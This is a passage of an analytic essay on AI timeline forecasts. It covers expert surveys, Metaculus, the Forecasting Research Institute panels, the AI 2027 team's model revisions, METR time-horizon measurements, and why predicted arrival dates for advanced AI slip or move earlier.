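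Even for a single milestone, analysts must make choices before publishing a date. Some respondents name the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and others give the chance of arrival by fixed years. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such differences in framing shift forecasts by ten to fifteen years, even when the milestone's definition stays the same. Analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers and combine the curves. Adamczewski points out that both steps depend on judgement (*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, 2024).

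The second step can matter a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 95%, 35% and 20%. The average is 50%, so 2047 becomes the group's even-odds date, although two of the three think HLMI by then is unlikely. If analysts use the median instead, the chance by 2047 is only 35% and the group's date moves later. AI Impacts averages the curves. According to *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, which discusses Adamczewski's reanalysis, the median expert gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This sensitivity to method is a good reason to distrust the exact year 2047. It matters less for the trend, because using the same method in every round would tend to push all the dates in the same direction.

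### Metaculus

Users of Metaculus can revise their forecasts at any time, so its dates respond to news much faster than a survey's. The site has two long-running questions, one about the first general AI system and an easier one about "weakly general" AI. The median for general AI fell from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. It was October 2032 on the site's July 2026 question list, with about 1,900 forecasters, so almost all of the movement took place between 2021 and 2023.

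The forecast date stayed the same for three years, while the expected wait shrank from about ten years to about six. The passing years alone should have pushed the date later, so either forecasters saw enough progress to cancel out that drift or people who expected earlier dates joined.

The median forecast for weakly general AI did move later, from 2027 in August 2025 to August 2028 in July 2026. It moved by about as much time as had passed, so forecasters still expected the milestone in roughly two years. This matches the complaint that AI is always the same distance away. However, eleven months is a short period, and forecasts for the stricter question don't show this pattern.

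Sarma and colleagues note that Metaculus dates have moved earlier even for questions that include a robotics test, which a text-only system could not pass. They describe an overall fall from 50 years away to 5, as of 2025. This is steeper than the fall in the general-AI medians, which were 28 years away in 2021 and 10 in 2023, so the size of the shift depends on the question and the starting year.

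### The Forecasting Research Institute

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) compared the forecasts of AI experts with those of superforecasters, people who have done unusually well at predicting shorter-term events. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" as 2060 and the experts' as 2046. But in a follow-up survey, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. That survey defined AGI as low-cost AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation of the world. The samples were small, with just over thirty superforecasters and about two dozen experts.

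*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the Institute's standing panel of computer scientists, economists, technologists and others, who make monthly forecasts. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Institute reported a median AGI date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates are later than those on Metaculus, but the definition of AGI is very demanding. AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so AGI would not have arrived if good tax lawyers were still better than AI, even if AI met the standard in every other occupation.

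Both dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. An expert who agrees and gives 2050 as the conditional median puts the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. To reach 50% overall, the conditional chance must rise to 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%, which happens some time after 2050. The experts' unconditional median is therefore later than the published one.

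The Institute counts AGI as having arrived when most panelists agree that it has, so its experts are partly predicting one another's opinions. *Introducing LEAP* records that the Institute first presented the result of a similar question as the probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. After criticism from a blogger called titotal, the Institute reworded the result to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to call progress rapid in 2030. These claims differ because someone certain that progress will be slow could still expect 23% of colleagues to disagree. The panel's forecast date for AGI is likely to fall after AGI itself, because the panel may be slow to recognise it.

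The superforecasters' date moved from 2060 to 2047 and the experts' from 2046 to 2050, but the questions were too different for these changes to show a trend. Even so, the superforecasters have probably become much less sceptical. If they think AGI is about as likely to arrive before 2100 as the experts do (80%), they now give it about a 40% chance by 2047, compared with 13% by 2070 in the earlier follow-up survey. Part of the difference may come from the new definition, which leaves out physical jobs. They may also become less sceptical still, since Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress even more than AI experts had.

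## Why did the AI 2027 authors change their dates?

In 2025, the *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates later, largely because they found errors and omissions in their own model. In 2026, they moved them earlier three times because AI was improving at coding and AI research faster than they had expected. The table shows the median dates of Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, the two who have published forecasts throughout.

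| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder (SC) | 2028 | 2030 |
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 (mode 2027) | 2031 |
| December 2025–January 2026 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| December 2025–January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | TED-AI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
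| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | During 2027 | During 2027 |
| November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range for the whole team) | As for Kokotajlo |

The superhuman coder, the milestone used in April 2025, was harder to reach than AC. It had to match a company whose programmers were all as good as its best one, worked thirty times as fast and had thirty copies each. Kokotajlo's coding date moved from 2028 to late 2029 even though switching to the easier milestone should have made it earlier.

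The medians also don't show how unsure the forecasters are. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published the dates by which they gave AC a 10% and a 90% chance of arriving. Kokotajlo's dates were January 2027 and April 2030, and Lifland's were June 2027 and October 2070. Their co-author Brendan Halstead, publishing his own forecast for the first time, had a median of January 2029.

Since August, all of the team's dates have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, the forecasters hadn't decided whether to allow for government intervention, and some had explicitly assumed the opposite of what their documentation implied. This change alone may have made the August dates slightly earlier.

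### How the December 2025 model works

The AI Futures Model simulates a leading AI company in three stages. The first ends when coding is fully automated (AC). The second ends when AI also has the research taste of the best human researchers (SAR), and the third ends when AI reaches the limits of intelligence.

The simplest way to date the end of the first stage would be to draw METR's time-horizon trend into the future and see when it reaches a length that seems long enough for an Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project rejected this because the trend depends on what companies put into research. Compute and staff may grow more slowly in future, which would bend the trend down, while AI that speeds up research would bend it up. The model therefore links time horizons to effective compute instead of to the calendar:

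1. Estimate how the time horizon grows as effective compute grows.
2. Choose the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need.
3. Read off the effective compute at which AI would reach that time horizon.
4. Simulate the growth of compute, staff, AI assistance and software efficiency until the company has that much effective compute.

The date at the end of step 4 is the date for AC. The team runs the simulation many times with different parameter values. The model's probability of AC by a given year is the share of runs that reach it by then.

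Step 1 needs an assumption about the shape of the curve. Under exponential growth, every doubling of the time horizon takes equally long, so the horizon never becomes infinite. Kokotajlo and Lifland think AI will eventually beat people at coding tasks of any length, which would mean the horizon becomes infinite at some date. They therefore prefer a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling is faster than the last. To use invented numbers, if the first doubling took five months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would take 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 months in total.

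The choice of curve can change the forecast date more than any new data. When Kokotajlo replaced the superexponential curve with an exponential one and kept his other parameters the same, his forecast for AC moved five years later, to 2034. An exponential curve with the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, gave 2030.

Step 2 is even more of a guess. In December 2025 Kokotajlo's median requirement was an 80% time horizon of three years, but he wondered whether a horizon of one month might be enough or whether it would have to be a hundred years. He also worried about the measurements. He believed METR had used more skilled people to time the longer tasks than the shorter ones, and that its curve-fitting method could give a model a shorter time horizon after it improved at some of the tasks. He still considered the METR trend the best single piece of evidence.

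In the second stage, time horizons no longer affect the result. Progress depends on how good the AI's research taste is when coding becomes automatic, how quickly that taste improves, and how much a company gains from faster coding when a shortage of chips is delaying its experiments.

The third stage is the "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI without needing human researchers. Whether it really is explosive depends largely on a number the team calls *b*. Suppose AI has doubled the speed of software research. The next doubling takes *b* times as long as the first, the one after that takes *b* times as long again, and so on. If *b* is below 1, the total time for all later doublings stays finite:

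total time = first doubling ÷ (1 − *b*)

If *b* is 0.7, roughly the value in the *AI 2027* model, and the first doubling takes six months, infinitely many doublings would take 20 months in total. In practice, the limits of intelligence would stop the process before then. If *b* is 1.2, the first three doublings take 6, 7.2 and 8.6 months, so progress continues but slows down.

The new model's median value of *b* is 1.2 when better research taste is the only source of improvement. In 38% of its simulations *b* is below 1, and in 17% the explosion is at least as aggressive as in *AI 2027*. In some of the others the explosion fizzles out, and the company needs more compute to reach ASI. Lifland gave a 30% chance of getting from AC to ASI within a year and a 60% chance within three.

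### The "delay" to 2034

In January 2026, newspapers reported the new model as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". According to TechCentral.ie, his team now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence in 2034. Capacity's *Former OpenAI researcher pushes back AGI timeline* also gave 2034, as did tportal's *AI bi mogao biti 'posljednja tehnologija koju će čovječanstvo izgraditi'*, a Croatian account of a story in *The Independent*.

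Kokotajlo and Lifland replied on their blog that several articles had compared two different kinds of date. The old date, 2027, was a mode (the single most likely year), while the new one was the model's output with every parameter set to its median value. The articles also presented the new result as Kokotajlo's view, although it came from Lifland's parameter values, which the model's website displayed by default. The AI Futures Project has since changed the default.

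Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for TED-AI moved later by about two and a half years, and Lifland's by about three and a half. Both shifts are much smaller than the seven years between 2027 and 2034, so the articles exaggerated Kokotajlo's delay. Neither man forecast 2034. Lifland's median for TED-AI was already January 2035, and ASI is a harder milestone, so the date in the articles was, if anything, too early for him.

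The reporters had some excuse. The team had put Kokotajlo's later median in a footnote to a scenario called *AI 2027*. He had considered moving the story back by about a year, but decided that this would take a lot of time and change little. The team also concedes that it didn't report its old medians or its new mode very prominently. And the reporters were right that Kokotajlo expected autonomous coding later than before. He had written in November 2025 that progress was "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". According to a comment under the AI Futures Project's post, the team wrote to the publications' general contact addresses, and only one replied, denying that anything was wrong.

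### Did chips and electricity cause the delay?

Some coverage attributed the later dates to physical limits. For example, 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, an article on a Japanese technology site, claimed that the old model assumed software progress would accelerate endlessly, while the new one accounted for power shortages, delays in building data centres and limits on chip supply.

In the team's published breakdown, which uses Lifland's median parameters, the forecast date for the superhuman coder moved by about five years, from January 2027 in one version of the old model to December 2031 in the new one.

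| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automatic | About 2 years later |
| New parameter values, mostly for the growth of time horizons | About 1 year later |
| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | About 1 year later |
| Experiments need compute as well as researchers | About 1 year later |

Only the third of these changes could reflect a shortage of chips or electricity, so such shortages could explain at most about one year of the five. The team doesn't say how much of that year comes from compute and how much from staff. They do say that chip production and energy could slow growth, as could investment and recruitment, so 一色 is right that the model allows for physical limits. None of the four changes is specifically about power stations or building delays.

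The year for experiments corrects for the old model's assumption that software progress needs only researchers. Researchers also have to test their ideas on chips, so doubling research labour doesn't double the pace of progress. This would be true even if chip supply grew exactly as planned, so the year isn't a forecast of a compute shortage.

The largest change, about two years, came from correcting how the old model handled AI's help with research. If AI doubled the speed of research, the old model in effect doubled the growth rate of software efficiency forever. But ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the same effort achieves less and less. The team hadn't realised that the old model ignored this.

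The old model also overestimated how much AI would speed up research before the arrival of a superhuman coder. Suppose a superhuman coder would make research 16 times as fast (an invented figure). The old model assumed that an AI halfway to that level, measured in factors of ten of effective compute, would already make research four times as fast, because each half of the progress would multiply the speed by four. The new model assumes a smaller speedup from such an AI. A programming bug caused about half of this difference.

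The team considers these corrections more important than any new evidence about AI from 2025. Time horizons at the 80% success rate had grown more slowly than the team had predicted, but this accounted for only 0.6 of the five years.

Lifland's personal forecast moved much less than the model's because he had never fully trusted the old model. His median for the superhuman coder was 2030 when the two versions of that model gave 2027 and 2028. With the new model, his date for AC was again later than the model's, by about a year and a half, mostly to allow for mistakes he couldn't identify. But his date for TED-AI was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model left out the possibility that AI would speed up the design and production of hardware.

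### Why the dates moved earlier in 2026

In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought AI progress was more likely than not to slow down within a year or two. Companies had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and he doubted they could keep expanding it at the same pace. He wrote that he would move his dates earlier if time horizons kept growing or if AI revenue at least quadrupled during 2026, and later if revenue only doubled.

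The slowdown hadn't come by April. METR had published a new version of its test suite, which showed a faster trend, and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had continued that trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one.

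A simplified calculation shows how much each change matters. If the 80% time horizon starts at one hour and a working year has 2,000 hours, reaching three years takes about 12.6 doublings. That is 69 months at 5.5 months per doubling, or 50 months at four. Lowering the requirement to one year reduces the total to 44 months. The faster trend saves about 19 months, and the lower requirement about 6. Kokotajlo's actual date moved by roughly 18 months, less than the calculated 25, presumably because his superexponential curve already made the later doublings short.

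The faster trend is also better supported than the lower requirement. Kokotajlo lowered the requirement because Opus 4.6 impressed him, which nobody can check against a measurement. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project also noted that Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, had reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release, and that Anthropic's total revenue was still growing about tenfold a year.

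In August, Lifland and colleagues gave more weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, than to time horizons. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assumed that the uplift minus 1 would grow exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The wait is then:

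5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) = 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21 months

This gives May 2028. His final date was six months earlier because, in the full model, uplift grows faster as AC approaches.

The current uplift is the least reliable of Kokotajlo's three numbers. In a METR study, AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated an uplift of about 4 in an internal survey, which is probably too high. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, the simple formula gives AC in May 2029 for an uplift of 1.2 and in September 2027 for an uplift of 4.

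Three methods, based on uplift, revenue and time horizons, gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date for AC, which made him somewhat more confident. Their agreement is only mild support for the date, because one person chose the parameters for all three and the team admits it may have subconsciously chosen values that confirmed its existing views.

Changes in expected compute had little to do with these revisions. The August model still used the compute projections from December 2025, so a better outlook for chips can't have brought its dates forward. Halstead's expectations for spending on AI infrastructure had risen since then, and including that increase would move the dates even earlier.

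The largest revision came in November, after METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, a speedup this large had less than a 4% chance of happening by November. On this measure, AI progress was now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

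The team then estimated the date of SAR in several ways. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. Extrapolating exponentially from staff estimates of how much AI sped up their work gave mid-2028. The team also took its existing model and kept only the runs in which AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. Their median date for SAR was February 2027, only three months later. When the team also required AI to have been making progress 1.2 times as fast in May, the dates moved later.

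The February 2027 estimate deserves less trust than the simpler ones. A model that gave the observed speed-up such a low chance was probably wrong about something important, and keeping only its most extreme runs doesn't correct the error. The team looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the post might contain mistakes, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the overall picture.

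### From SAR to TED-AI

The economist Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the team drew too much from METR's findings. Those findings show AI speeding up AI research, so they are relevant to when a SAR might arrive. They don't show how long it would then take to reach TED-AI, and many people with later dates disagree with the team about that step.

Those people often expect data to be the obstacle. An AI can quickly test a new training method on a computer, but it may take months or years to learn whether a business strategy or legal argument succeeded, and success may be hard to define. A SAR could therefore be brilliant at improving AI and still lack the experience to beat the best lawyers or managers. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't studied it enough to take a firm position. He argues that METR's findings give people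 who already believed in it no reason to change their minds.

This is a good objection, and the team's own notes support it, describing the model's translation from skill at AI research to general ability as "very rough". The team also doesn't treat the step as automatic. If a member gave SAR a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 (an invented figure) and TED-AI a 35% chance (the team's lowest figure), then TED-AI would follow that year in only half of the cases where SAR arrived.

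Kokotajlo had offered a partial answer in December 2025. He accepted that current AI might be much worse than people at learning from small amounts of data and at continuing to learn on the job. But he thought AI could automate most AI research without these abilities, and that the faster research would soon produce them. If he is right, a SAR could overcome the data bottleneck by inventing AI that needs less data. But if some experience can only come from waiting for real-world results, better learning methods would shorten the delay without removing it. METR's findings don't settle which is true.

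Tadepalli also doubts the reported uplift. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said that AI made their work up to 12 times as fast. He calculates that with even a sevenfold speed-up, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models, and he doubts its researchers would accept that trade. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep using the newest models instead of GPT-5.2, which by his calculation implies an uplift of only about 1.3. The two companies may really differ, and going back to an older model isn't the same as giving up AI altogether. Even so, the gap is large enough to cast doubt on any SAR date based on staff's estimates of their own productivity.

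In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a view much closer to the team's. Unlike Tadepalli, he expects a SAR to lead quickly to TED-AI, because it could build better AI. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also thinks the evidence should have moved forecasts months earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he points out that six weeks before METR's report, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had already given an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times. If he is right, part of November's jump was a delayed reaction to what companies had already said. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if companies did nothing to slow down and still had nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028.

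## Why do predicted dates slip?

A predicted date tends to slip in any year when the milestone doesn't arrive, because the earliest dates are no longer possible. This doesn't mean the forecast was mistaken, but some slippage does come from mistakes. Errors in the *AI 2027* model, for example, caused part of the later revisions to its dates. Critics suggest four other causes of error: people redefine milestones as AI improves, predicting near dates attracts money and attention, company leaders keep promising results in two or three years, and tests overstate AI's abilities. The evidence is strongest for the last of these. Yet in the 18 months before October 2026, most forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve.

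### Slipping without a mistake

Suppose a forecaster gives some milestone a 10% chance of arriving in each year, provided it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it is still missing after *n* years is 0.9ⁿ, which falls to one half when

n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6 years

If a forecaster gives the milestone a 10% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't already arrived, their median date at the start of 2027 is 6.6 years away, in the summer of 2033. If 2027 passes without the milestone, the median is again 6.6 years away, in the summer of 2034. The date slips by a year for each year that passes without the milestone, even though the forecaster's estimate of the yearly chance hasn't changed.

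Other beliefs make the date slip more slowly. Someone who thinks arrival is equally likely at any time from 2030 to 2050 has a median of 2040. If it hasn't happened by 2035, only 2035 to 2050 remains, so the median becomes 2042.5. The date has moved two and a half years later in five years, so the milestone is still getting closer. Before 2030 the date doesn't move at all, because this forecaster never expected arrival by then.

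A predicted date can also move back by more than a year for each year that passes, even when the forecaster updates correctly on the evidence. For example, a forecaster might not know whether current methods are good enough. If they are, the milestone has a 20% chance of arriving each year, and if they aren't, 2%. At the start of 2027 the forecaster considers both possibilities equally likely, which gives a median arrival date of 2035. If five years pass without the milestone, the chance that current methods are good enough falls from 50% to 27%, and the median moves back 16 years to 2051.

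The probability of arrival by a fixed date follows a stricter rule. With a 10% chance each year, the chance of arrival by the end of 2031 is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% at the start of 2027. A year later, there is a 10% chance that the milestone has arrived, which makes the probability 100%, and a 90% chance that it hasn't, which leaves 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34.4%. The average of the two is

0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 34.4% = 41%

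which is the original forecast. This holds for any consistent set of beliefs. A forecaster who could tell today that the probability would, on average, be lower next year would already have a reason to lower it.

A sound forecaster's probabilities rise and fall over time, but nobody should be able to predict their overall direction. If a forecaster's probabilities for many milestones consistently fall more than they rise, the forecaster is too optimistic. Superintelligence is only one milestone, and until it arrives people see only the years without it, but those years are still evidence. Twenty years without superintelligence have a 12% chance of occurring if the yearly chance of arrival is 10%, but less than a one in a thousand chance if it is 30%. A long wait is therefore strong evidence against confident early forecasts and much weaker evidence against cautious ones.

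### Redefining the milestone

Predicted dates can keep slipping forever, even as AI improves, if people raise the bar whenever AI gets near it. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes a similar cycle with tests, in which AI usually learns to ace a benchmark soon after its release and researchers replace it with a harder one whose scores aren't comparable. The term AGI has a similar problem. Henry Papadatos, who runs the French non-profit SaferAI, told the Irish Examiner that the term made sense when AI could only play chess or Go, but means less now that systems are already quite general.

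Raising the standard for AI can be reasonable when a test turns out to be easier than the ability it was supposed to measure. By 2018, for example, language models were beating people on a reading-comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks.

However, changes in definition don't explain the main revisions in published forecasts. Since 2016, the researcher surveys have used the same definition of HLMI, which requires machines to be able to do every task, and their dates moved earlier. The AI Futures Project switched to an easier coding milestone in 2025, but its dates still moved later.

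A loose definition can also let a company meet a date. In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and that September it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had succeeded. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of only four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI can fairly claim success because its definition allows for human direction, but someone who imagined an intern that could work alone for a few days would say that it missed the date.

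### Incentives and "two to three years"

AI companies need investors and staff, and predicting that AGI will arrive soon helps to attract both. People who make these predictions rarely face serious consequences if they are wrong. Dates for self-driving cars have slipped in a similar way. Elon Musk has been promising for about a decade that fully self-driving Teslas are roughly a year away.

Critics accuse Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, of doing the same with AGI. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that within two or three years, an AI might seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. About 18 months later, he thought a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. Both predictions looked two or three years ahead, but the second was about AI that can do original science, which is much harder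 than holding a conversation. The first prediction arguably came true, and the second is still open.

The more confident a forecaster claimed to be, the more repeatedly missed dates count against them. Suppose someone always gives a 50% chance that superintelligent AI will arrive within three years. If those odds are correct, there is still a 31% chance that five years will pass without it. If they always give a 90% chance, that figure falls to 2%. Company leaders rarely attach a probability to their dates, which makes it hard to show that their forecasts were wrong.

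Some predicted dates do not slip. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company's internal goal was to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and added that it might "totally fail". Eleven months later OpenAI was still aiming for March 2028, so the time remaining had fallen from 29 months to 18.

The best way to test the incentive theory is to compare company leaders' past forecasts with what happened. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compares forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and finds that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Developments they predicted within six months took six to 18 months. If longer forecasts were delayed by the same proportion, a development predicted in three years would take three to nine, but an 18-month record is too short to test this.

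Outside evaluators also face pressures. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it can study their internal data only if they cooperate. Mother Jones reports that one co-author of METR's November study of Anthropic received a job offer from the company during the project and declined it. Anthropic also redacted the most important evidence in the study, saying the evidence could help competitors. Other researchers can't properly check METR's conclusions, though none of this shows that the conclusions are wrong.

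### Tests and real work

METR's time horizons come mainly from tasks that a computer can mark, and METR's own researchers have listed ways in which these tasks differ from ordinary work. They note, for example, that the AI doesn't have to deal with other agents and seldom has to use a limited resource sparingly. Witkin cites this list against them in *Against the METR graph*. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that succeeding half the time is a low bar for anyone who needs reliable work.

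The measurements are also very noisy. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that the confidence interval around the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already solve some of the hardest tasks in the suite. The apparent acceleration in early 2026 might have been partly due to noise.

Even perfect measurements of separate tasks might not show when AI could take over a whole project. A programmer who finishes one part of a large project has usually learned something about the rest, and may eventually rethink the entire approach. Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* points out that an AI agent that loses its memory after each part can't do this.

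*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a direct test in which researchers gave AI agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and six days. The researchers who had written the papers reviewed the results and firmly rejected both. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them on the basis of poor or synthetic data, and they left more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had done the work and may have preferred their own approach. But METR found a similar weakness when it updated its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). AI models tried to design new evaluations for METR, and its staff judged none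 of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Naam tried to measure how far the tests overstate real performance. OpenAI and Google had both published success rates for tasks that their own staff gave to AI, grouped by how long a person would need. Naam used these to work out the longest tasks on which the AI succeeded 80% of the time. They were tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for impossible requests and faulty tools.

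He then compared these times with forecasts. For the models METR has tested, the 80% time horizon doubles with roughly every five-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Forecasts based on that pattern were 33 times as long as OpenAI's actual time horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high.

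These factors delay forecast dates less than their size suggests, because exponential growth makes up such gaps quickly. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 20 months at four months each, and a factor of 100 takes 27 months. If the gap stayed the same size, it would delay a milestone by about two years. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. Between June and October, OpenAI's actual 80% time horizon grew much more slowly than either the METR trend or *AI 2027* implied.

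Whether real work is falling behind depends heavily on the success rate, as OpenAI's figures show. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update with the same main title as the September report, gives the share of tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's S-shaped curve to each month's two figures gives a rough estimate of the time horizons. The 50% horizon grows from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling every five months, which is close to METR's trend. The 80% horizon grows only from about 13 minutes to 16. Agents have become much better at long tasks while still failing at many short ones. This is only an illustration, because two points are very few for fitting a curve and the 80% figures lie far outside the range those points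 cover. Still, it suggests that a forecast for AI that people can leave unsupervised should be later than one for AI used where people can catch the failures and rerun the task.

Naam's comparison has other limits. METR times people who are generally skilled, while a specialist who knows the work may be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates reflect its specialists' speed, this difference could reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold. OpenAI also warned, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), that part of the improvement since March may come from researchers delegating different tasks. They might pick tasks that suit AI, which would exaggerate progress, or trust better models with harder work, which would understate it. A single time horizon also averages over very uneven abilities. Agents succeeded at 79% of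 tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

Naam's conclusion also conflicts with an earlier result. METR had rated its test tasks for "messiness", and Todd notes in another essay that AI did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. That would mean AI reaches a given level on messy tasks later, but by a constant delay. However, none of those tasks was as messy as original research, so OpenAI's data are more relevant to the automation of AI research, even though they cover less than a year.

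METR's finding that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled has the same weakness as its time horizons. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress from 2023 to 2025, the baseline, may have been unusually slow. METR thought the true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times. OpenAI found much less acceleration in its own models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, reports that OpenAI's version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024.

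### Forecasts that were too slow

If forecasters were generally too excited about AI, they should also have been too optimistic about the test scores and sales of the past two years. Todd found that they were mostly too cautious, AI experts included, though superforecasters and the public did worst. He took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel himself, and his own forecasts show the same error:

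| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% solved by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
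| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Major unsolved maths problem | Median AI author in 2024: about 2054 | OpenAI claimed one in September 2026; not yet formally validated |

The Institute also says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its own panel substantially underestimates progress. Even Naam concedes in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that forecasters have "repeatedly underestimated AI progress" and that he could well be the next to do so.

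Todd attributes his missed forecasts to two mistakes. First, AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he put many of his forecasts halfway between the new trend and the old one. Second, he failed to see that on many benchmarks, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so low scores can climb very quickly. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his forecasts became more accurate.

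The misses are therefore less independent than they look, because one underestimate of the trend could make a dozen forecasts about maths, programming and revenue wrong at once. But most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

A forecaster who is good at predicting benchmark results could still be bad at predicting when AGI will arrive. Benchmarks cover the abilities that are easiest to test, but AGI requires every necessary ability, including the last to arrive. If it needs five abilities, each with an independent 80% chance of arriving by 2030, the chance of having all five by then is 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%. A forecaster could predict dates that are too late for the four abilities that benchmarks measure and still predict AGI far too early, because the fifth takes until 2045. The record of underestimating benchmark progress is therefore a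 good reason to move forecasts for coding and maths earlier, but a weaker reason to move forecasts for AGI.

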